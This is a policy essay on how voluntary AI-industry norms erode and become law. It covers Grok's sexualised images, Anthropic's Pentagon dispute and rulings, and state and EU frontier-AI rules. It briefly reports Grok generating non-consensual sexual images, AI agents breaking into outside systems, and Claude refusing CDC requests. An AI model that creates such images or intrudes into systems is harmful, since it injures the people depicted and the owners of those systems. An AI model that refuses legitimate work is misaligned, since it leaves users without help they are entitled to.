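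Apple and Google took no visible action against Grok and X, which were still in their app stores as of late January despite an open letter from 28 women's groups and other campaigners. Both companies' rules forbid apps that create such images, and both had removed similar tools from smaller developers. Google also had a conflict of interest, since Gemini competes with Grok.

Users did not punish X either, at least at first. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced record engagement on 6 January without mentioning the images. Musk initially laughed at the pictures and praised the growth in users, according to Harrison Dupré. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. No public figures show whether subscribers or business customers later left.

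### How a scandal can protect a norm

In the five-firm model, when one firm abandons the norm, keeping it becomes more of a disadvantage for the others. xAI's break may have had the opposite effect, because its rivals saw what they could lose by doing the same.

Suppose a company expects to earn 1 unit from an adult mode, while a scandal would cost it 20. Launching is worthwhile only if the chance of a scandal is below 5 per cent. A company that put the chance at 2 per cent would launch, because its expected loss from a scandal would be 0.4, less than the 1 it expects to earn. If a rival's scandal led it to raise its estimate to 10 per cent, the expected loss would rise to 2 and it would hold back. It would do so because it had learned from its rival's mistake, without any punishment or agreement between the companies. OpenAI's real numbers are private, but the investors' question about a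 small upside involves the same comparison.

This check deters would-be imitators but does little to restrain the firm that defected first. Grok kept producing the images in private, and xAI faced its heaviest lawsuits almost a year later. The check also depends on a company having a reputation worth protecting.

The lesson was unusually clear for several reasons. The harm came within days, and Grok posted its images in public, where outsiders could count them. Victims could recognise themselves and complain, as one woman did when she wrote "Immediately delete this" under a sexualised picture of herself. Much of the public already regarded the worst images as crimes, so nobody had to argue that they were harmful.

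OpenAI's council had warned about a slower harm, emotional dependence on a chatbot, which develops over months in private conversations. It is hard to say in any one case what the chatbot caused. OpenAI heard the warning in January and decided to proceed.

Many of the practices that frontier labs expect of one another guard against risks more like the second kind, or against harms that may never happen. If a lab halves its testing time, protects its model weights poorly or trains on its models' written reasoning, there may be no victim for years, and outsiders may never learn of the lapse. Someone who used a model to help make a biological weapon would cause obvious harm, but investigators might struggle to establish which model had helped, and any lesson would come only after people had died.

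Until something goes wrong, a lab that cuts corners may lead its rivals to think that doing so is safer than they had assumed. Suppose a lab puts the chance of a disaster at 5 per cent per release, and holds that estimate as firmly as if it had seen one disaster in 20 releases. If a careless rival then made 20 more releases without a disaster, the lab would count one in 40 and lower its estimate to 2.5 per cent. That is a reasonable way to learn, and Barkett and colleagues think it is also how standards drift. Reports of near misses, such as a dangerous model that a lab almost released, could correct the estimate before anyone was hurt, but the lab that had the near miss would usually have to publish it.

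## Military use limits: when the customer penalises the firm that keeps them

xAI ran into lawsuits after it broke a convention. Anthropic ran into trouble in 2026 for keeping one. It refused to sign a contract clause that at least three rivals accepted in some form, and the Pentagon responded by trying to cut it off from every company that does business with the US military.

### How the bars on military work came down

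In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out building weapons, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. Microsoft and Amazon said the same year they would keep serving the military, so these limits never covered the whole industry. But several AI companies later wrote similar limits into their rules for users.

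| Company | Earlier limit | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | January 2024: dropped "military and warfare", kept a ban on weapons | Simpler rules, and some national security work fits its mission |
| Anthropic | No weapons, censorship or hostile hacking | June 2024: exceptions for selected government agencies, such as for foreign intelligence analysis | Useful public work, with safeguards in the contract |
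| Meta | No military use of its Llama models | November 2024: exception for US agencies and their contractors | Keeping the US ahead of China in open models |
| Google | No weapons, no surveillance beyond accepted norms | February 2025: removed both pledges | A global contest for AI leadership, which democracies should lead |

None of the four named a rival lab as its reason, though Meta and Google cited competition between countries. Meta was also in an awkward position because Reuters had just reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on Llama despite the ban.

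The order of events could fit a slow cascade. Each company could see that the one before it had faced little more than criticism, and by December 2024 OpenAI was working with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. But a common cause explains the changes at least as well, because the models had become useful for intelligence and planning and the government was ready to pay for them. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), based on documents The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, reports that all four agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

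### The demand for all lawful uses

By then Anthropic's terms for national security customers were fairly permissive. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but still ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who now uses the title Secretary of War, told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts.

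Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to remove the general promise to pause. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

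Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. The formal designation came on 3 March. On 4 March the official who had written the supporting memo emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and said "we are very close here".

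### What the other labs signed

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It published the agreement's main clauses and tightened the one on surveillance a few days later, after its users and staff objected. Axios had already reported that xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard, and in April The Information reported similar terms for Google.

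| Company | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | Barred, even if lawful | Mass surveillance barred, even if lawful |
| OpenAI's published terms | Barred where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Google's terms, as reported | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight, but no right to veto lawful operations | The same |
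| xAI's terms, as reported | No limit beyond the law | No limit beyond the law |

OpenAI's weapons clause adds little to the rules the Pentagon already follows. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not mean that a person approves each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. The amended surveillance clause goes further because it covers personal data the government buys from brokers. OpenAI also kept some practical controls by using its own safety filters and running the models only in the cloud, which makes it harder to build them into a weapon. Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he wrote it on the day his company lost its place to OpenAI.

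Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company shared Anthropic's two limits and that the Pentagon should offer every lab the same terms and should not have labelled Anthropic a risk. OpenAI did not say so in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists appeals court briefs supporting Anthropic from former judges, retired officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities, but none from a rival lab. Microsoft, which had invested in Anthropic, filed a supporting brief in the San Francisco case.

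Trade associations also filed briefs, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), to which Google belongs. The associations' brief in San Francisco focused on cancelled contracts and the fear that other suppliers could be next. A company can support that argument through its association without publicly endorsing a limit on weapons, and this was the closest Google came to backing Anthropic.

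### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the first designation and the government-wide ban. In April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the second designation. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, this meant defense contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and other federal agencies could keep buying it.

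Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned to do this. The Pentagon's memo had warned that the company could disable Claude during an operation, but Anthropic showed that it cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped arguing otherwise. Lin also thought the government's conduct did not fit its fears. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat, and officials later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She added that the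 Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law can apply to a supplier with no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his explanation that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that those restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks government users wanted. The Pentagon could refuse updates to Claude, but it would then be stuck with an ageing model.

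The two courts also saw the same incidents differently. In 2025, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. After the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role. Katsas thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin gave weight to Amodei's statement to the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection.

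Both judges inferred the Pentagon's motive from what it had previously tolerated. Lin noted that it had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years and given the company a top-secret clearance, so the limits alone could hardly explain the punishment. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and had still won a $200 million contract, so the campaigning could hardly explain it. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's timeline. Anthropic gave its final refusal on 26 February and did so in public, so the dates cannot show whether the Pentagon was reacting to the refusal or to its publicity. Lin also had as evidence a government filing that she read as conceding that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the clause.

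Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals court's ruling. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, since the law lists it alongside verbs such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's logic does seem to permit this. Every lab trains restrictions into its models, so OpenAI's safety filters could in principle meet the majority's definition too. The industry group CCIA raised a similar concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), objecting that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain.

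Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record of the debates suggests that Congress had other threats in mind. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case because the court had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

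### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's main argument, which does not depend on the wording of either law, is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget or change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. After the appeals court's April decision, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company". If every supplier added its own list of forbidden uses, officers would have to keep track of several private rulebooks during a war and trust that the software would not refuse an order. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

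The Pentagon also denied wanting either use that Anthropic ruled out. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had "no interest" in the mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limits would have restricted the Pentagon very little in practice, and it was defending a principle. Anthropic was too, and both sides had reason to think about what a later administration might want.

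Anthropic's reply is stronger on the word "lawful" than on democracy. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and the executive branch makes the first judgement about what surveillance law allows, often in secret. An "all lawful uses" clause therefore leaves most of the decision with the department that wants to use the model. Amodei said that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and claimed only a right to decide what his company sells. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief for the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

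The case for letting elected officials decide gives the Pentagon a good reason to end a contract whose terms it dislikes, but a weaker reason to bar other companies from using the product. To justify the ban, the Pentagon had to rely on the claim that Claude was unreliable and on the difficulty of finding every place where contractors had built it in. Katsas accepted that a "clean break" was reasonable when the alternative was to examine each use by each contractor.

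### What the refusal cost Anthropic, and what it gained

Reuters reported that Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but in the court record the billions are a forecast. Anthropic estimated that if the full set of measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions". Lin's injunction blocked the widest measures within a month. The losses on record are smaller: more than a hundred business customers asked what the dispute meant for them, and one partner with a contract worth millions a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. In April, the appeals court called the financial risk "relatively contained".

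The government cited news reports of Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that the company had suffered no real stigma. Judge Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction. That is legally reasonable, but the injunction also means that nobody has observed what the full penalty would have done.

Consumers rewarded the company. Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, and Anthropic reported record sign-ups. The app had been climbing since the company's Super Bowl advertisements earlier that month, so the dispute was not the only cause. But consumer subscriptions could not easily make up the forecast loss. At $20 a month, more than 8 million new subscribers would have to pay for a full year to bring in $2 billion.

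Staff at other labs also took Anthropic's side, with less effect than Google's employees had in 2018. Hundreds of people at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter backing the limits, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its Pentagon deal. OpenAI amended its contract but kept it, and Google signed its own two months later. Project Maven, the contract Google's employees had protested in 2018, was small, and Google earned almost nothing from the military at the time. By 2026 the labs were competing for the Pentagon's business.

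### When the buyer sets the price

Anthropic's July 2025 contract was worth at most $100 million a year, so a loss of even $2 billion would be at least 20 times that. An ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can withdraw only its own business, but the Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's sales to thousands of companies that also want Pentagon work. Even after Lin struck down Hegseth's order to contractors, the narrower designation had some of the same effect. A contractor that uses Claude in its accounts department and another model for a missile contract has to keep the two apart and be ready to prove that it does. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

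Lin called Hegseth's order a "secondary boycott" and held that he had no authority for it. Private companies that organised such a boycott would risk an antitrust suit, as the dress designers of the Fashion Originators' Guild found. Lin also noted that a public example deters others, who here would be the other AI companies and the defense contractors.

The five-firm model shows how a penalty like this could end a norm. Suppose a buyer imposes a penalty, b, on every firm that keeps the norm. A firm then needs a member-only benefit, e, of at least 2 + 0.75m + b to stay, where m is the number of firms that have already left. If e is 3 and no firm has left, all five stay as long as b is at most 1. Once one firm has left, any b above 0.25 drives out the next, and the rest follow.

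The size of b also depends on how many firms have already abandoned the norm. The Pentagon could hardly have cut off Claude if no other lab would supply a comparable model. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, but still allowed six months to replace Claude. The first labs to accept "all lawful uses" therefore made it easier for the Pentagon to punish a lab that refused. Anthropic refused anyway, so it must have valued its limits at more than the model's e of 3. Its reasons probably included its staff, its founders' convictions, and customers who choose it for its caution. A lab without these would have found it much harder to refuse.

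The Pentagon's threat would have been weaker if several labs had independently refused the clause. But agreeing to refuse together would have put them at risk under antitrust law. Like the lawyers in the 1990 Supreme Court case, they would have been competitors agreeing on what terms to offer a single buyer, although asking for limits on use instead of money might have helped their defence. The Justice Department enforces antitrust law, and its lawyers also defended the designation for the Pentagon in both courts.

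## Turning norms into law

A law can bind every firm to a practice, including one that has already dropped it. The European Union did this with some of the disinformation commitments that Twitter abandoned in 2023, but the companies that had not withdrawn then promised less.

### The EU disinformation code

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. Their promises included cutting off advertising money to sites that spread false stories, labelling political advertisements and giving researchers data. A stronger version in June 2022 had 44 commitments. Each company chose the ones that suited its services and reported on its progress.

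Musk bought Twitter that October. The next reports were due in early 2023, and Twitter was the only major platform not to submit a complete one, according to Time's *Twitter Withdraws From EU Disinformation Code, Commissioner Says*. Its report contained little data and no commitment to empower fact-checkers. Twitter left the code in May. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner who announced the exit, warned that legal obligations would soon replace the voluntary ones.

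He meant the Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest platforms that August. These platforms must assess each year what risks their services pose to elections and public debate, take reasonable measures against those risks, and pay for an independent audit. They must also keep a searchable archive of advertisements and let researchers study public data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

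The Act does not ban false statements that are otherwise lawful. The Commission could not order X to rejoin the code. It also could not simply require X to use professional fact-checkers, since X could argue that Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts, was a reasonable measure. But if a platform refuses to join such a code without a proper explanation, the Commission may consider that when deciding whether the platform has broken the Act.

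In December 2025, two years after opening an investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users, that its advertising archive was defective and that it had obstructed researchers. The last two findings cover much the same ground as parts of the code that Twitter had left, and those were the parts officials could check most easily. None of the three findings concerned how much disinformation X carried, and the Commission was still investigating information manipulation when it announced the fine.

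The other large platforms stayed in the code but reduced their commitments. In February 2025 the Commission and national regulators agreed to make the code a formal code of conduct under the Act from July, after which each large signatory's yearly audit would check whether it had kept its commitments. Google had told the Commission in January that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos and would drop the code's fact-checking commitments before the change took effect. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, calculated that the largest platforms had cut the measures they signed up to by nearly a third since 2022.

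The approaching audits explain these cuts better than Twitter's exit does, because a company risks more by making a promise that an auditor will check. Most of the cuts became public about two years after Twitter left. Politics had also changed, and Meta announced that same January that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States.

### What the AI laws took over

Three US states and the EU have now written some of the frontier labs' informal norms into law. California does so openly in SB 53. The law's findings (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025) describe publishing a safety framework as an industry best practice that the major developers had already established voluntarily, but add that not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public.

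| Law | Voluntary practice it took over | Who has the main duties | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety frameworks, model cards | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, sharing news of incidents | The same revenue threshold | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
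| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety frameworks, outside review | The same revenue threshold | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with its code for general-purpose AI | Model documentation, safety frameworks, outside evaluation | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

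SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Smaller developers of such models have lighter duties, including a basic report on each new model. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments for each model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The act's civil penalty applies only to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

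Lawmakers scaled back the bill before passing it. An earlier version required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law does not require them. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis.

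Amendments in March 2026 brought New York's law closer to California's. They replaced a threshold based on computing power with the revenue threshold and cut the penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's law still differs in allowing penalties of up to $3 million for each later violation, giving companies 72 hours to report an incident, and granting the state's financial regulator broad powers to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

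Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party each year to check their compliance, a duty with "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law goes further than the norm, since no lab routinely undergoes yearly compliance audits. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest, but those are voluntary.

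Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws amount to one standard. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call them an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because labs release their models nationwide. The second view fits the laws' texts better for the biggest labs, which would otherwise need a separate policy for each state.

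### Who refused the EU code

The EU's code for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts harmful to innovation.

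These refusals matter less than X's 2023 exit from the disinformation code did, because the AI Act applied to Meta and xAI from the start. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't has to show it some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission. In effect, the regulator gives signatories a members-only benefit, and one lab's refusal does not harm the others.

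xAI's choice is also informative. It had already broken its own limit on dishonest answers and released Grok 4 without a system card, yet it signed the chapter on safety. It objected to the other two, and the copyright chapter in particular could affect what data a lab trains on. That suggests that the safety chapter asked little that xAI found expensive, though xAI may also have wanted to avoid looking careless.

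### Whether a lab may lawfully rewrite its promise

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. The company sets its own thresholds and safeguards.

Suppose a lab's framework promises six weeks of testing before each release. If the lab tests for only two, the state can seek a penalty. But if it first changes the framework to promise two weeks, it complies with the new version. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it needs nobody's approval, and the act sets no standard for the justification. Pointing out that competitors test for two weeks would apparently be enough. A lab could also keep a competitor clause and invoke it without breaking the law.

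The timing leaves another gap, because a lab could shorten its testing on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. The attorney general might reasonably argue that a company must comply with the framework on its website, but the act does not settle the point. The lab would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model, so an attentive reader might notice the change sooner.

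SB 53 is much better at preventing complete silence. Without a law, a company can often avoid criticism by disclosing less. Under SB 53, a large developer violates the act if it withdraws its framework, skips the report on a new model or leaves out one of the ten subjects. A materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk is also a violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

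The $1 million cap weakens all of this. A lab with revenue of $20 billion a year earns that much in about 26 minutes. If releasing a model six weeks early were worth $50 million, the lab would have to expect the maximum penalty for more than 50 separate violations before the penalties alone deterred it. A lawsuit by the state would also bring bad publicity and force the lab to hand over documents, which may deter it more than the money. Under the EU's limit of 3 per cent of revenue, the same lab could be fined up to $600 million.

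In the five-firm model, a large enough penalty would prevent a cascade. A firm complies if the member-only benefit plus the penalty for leaving is at least 2 + 0.75m, where m is the number of firms already gone. With a penalty of 5 and no member-only benefit, the last firm would comply even after the other four had left. But this works only if the penalty applies to abandoning the practice. If each firm may rewrite its own rule, the five can still abandon the practice one after another, publishing a justification each time.

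European law gives officials more say over the level of protection. The code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess, and signatories must explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. New York's regulator might use its rule-making power to make the duties there more specific, but it is unclear whether it could set a minimum level of safety. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company complied, not whether its framework is strict enough.

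In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking, and the Midas Project said the company's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misbehaving models at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. The dispute depended on the wording of a rule that OpenAI had written and was now interpreting, and the act gives the attorney general no independent standard to judge it by.

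### OpenAI's two frameworks

On 28 May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets its legal duties. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one that the EU code requires. It aims at "baseline legal requirements". The older Preparedness Framework remains in use, and it includes practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic had made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

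It is tempting to see the legal document as a floor and the voluntary one as a higher standard, but each covers things that the other does not:

| | Legal document | Voluntary document |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest harm it is meant to prevent | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Subjects | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Hacking; biological and chemical weapons; AI that speeds up AI research |
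| Dangerous models still in development | No explicit promise to halt | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Careless rivals | No clause | May lower safeguards on four conditions |

The law therefore made OpenAI write about manipulation, which the company's own framework does not track, but it did not make OpenAI say much. In the section on manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no risk levels, whereas it sets three each for hacking and weapons.

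The Governance Framework also gives OpenAI wide discretion. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but it decides what is acceptable by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, so an outsider would find it hard to prove that it had broken the rule. The lack of a competitor clause makes little difference, since OpenAI can change the document and publish its reasons within 30 days. Its legal department oversees changes, and a board committee also oversees material ones.

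Separating the two documents probably reduces the legal risk of the voluntary one. If OpenAI broke its promise to halt development, the state would struggle to argue that the company had failed to comply with its official framework, because the framework doesn't include the promise. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would still apply, since it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore lawfully abandon the promise, but would risk breaking the law if it kept claiming to follow it.

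An innocent explanation for the division is that OpenAI may want to experiment with its safety rules without a lawyer checking whether each new idea creates a legal duty. If every ambitious promise became enforceable, companies might make fewer of them, as Google and other platforms did with the disinformation code.

### When a public promise becomes binding

Consumer-protection law can also apply to commitments that a company publishes voluntarily. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and a company can violate it by publishing a promise that it doesn't keep. The FTC has used Section 5 for more than 25 years against companies that broke their own privacy policies, although no general federal law requires a company to have one.

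The FTC has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their decisions, though it presumes that safety claims matter. For a first offence it can usually obtain only an order to stop, which often lasts 20 years. The large fines come when a company breaks the order. Twitter accepted an order in 2011 over its security failings, and in 2022 it paid $150 million for breaking it by targeting advertisements with phone numbers that people had supplied for account security.

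Applying this to a lab's framework would be difficult for two reasons. First, many passages express an intention or an expectation, and a company that changes its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. Second, a lab could partly defend itself by rewriting the promise. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, for loosening its privacy policy and then applying the new terms to data it had already collected. But a lab that loosens its rules for the next model takes nothing from customers who relied on the old rules, unless it lets them keep believing the old rules apply.

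The FTC's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI may test these ideas. In mid-October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer-protection violations, as part of an investigation begun that summer. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

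The FTC had subpoenaed evidence but had not accused either company of deception in those reports. If it does, the case could depend on what the companies have said about how they control their AI agents, which broke into outside systems during 2026. A ruling that such statements are enforceable would make every lab's public commitments more credible but riskier to publish. Some people will doubt the FTC's motives, because the same administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's label.

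### The US review before release

Federal officials began with an informal norm that AI companies let a government institute test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

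Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and did not get approval for a broad launch until July. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* reports that OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

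The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the review is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June. The timing supports this view, since OpenAI had just seen the public lose access to a rival's best models. But the Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The government might have restricted a model this good at hacking even if Anthropic had cooperated fully.

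The White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline and showed it to selected companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, without defining either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model. If that works as described, it would address a gap in most public promises, which focus on release even though a lab may already be using the model internally.

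Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on 1 September for the framework's text and the names of its participants, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown. Secrecy makes the framework a poor basis for a norm among the labs, because rivals might never find out if a company declined a review or handed over a weakened version of its model.

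The order may matter mainly as preparation for a compulsory system. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that any such system would need a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The state laws lack such a test and leave each company to test its own models.

### Objections to legislating

Law can make early practices hard to change. Safety frameworks date only from 2023, and Anthropic has admitted that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. SB 53 relies on the amount of computing power used in training, a measure that may become outdated. A developer that found a way to build equally dangerous models with less computing power would escape the act. The state must review the act's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to change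 them. The ten subjects are less of a problem because the act leaves the methods to each company. That flexibility also lets a company weaken its promise, so a stricter law would prevent some of that weakening but make early practices even harder to change.

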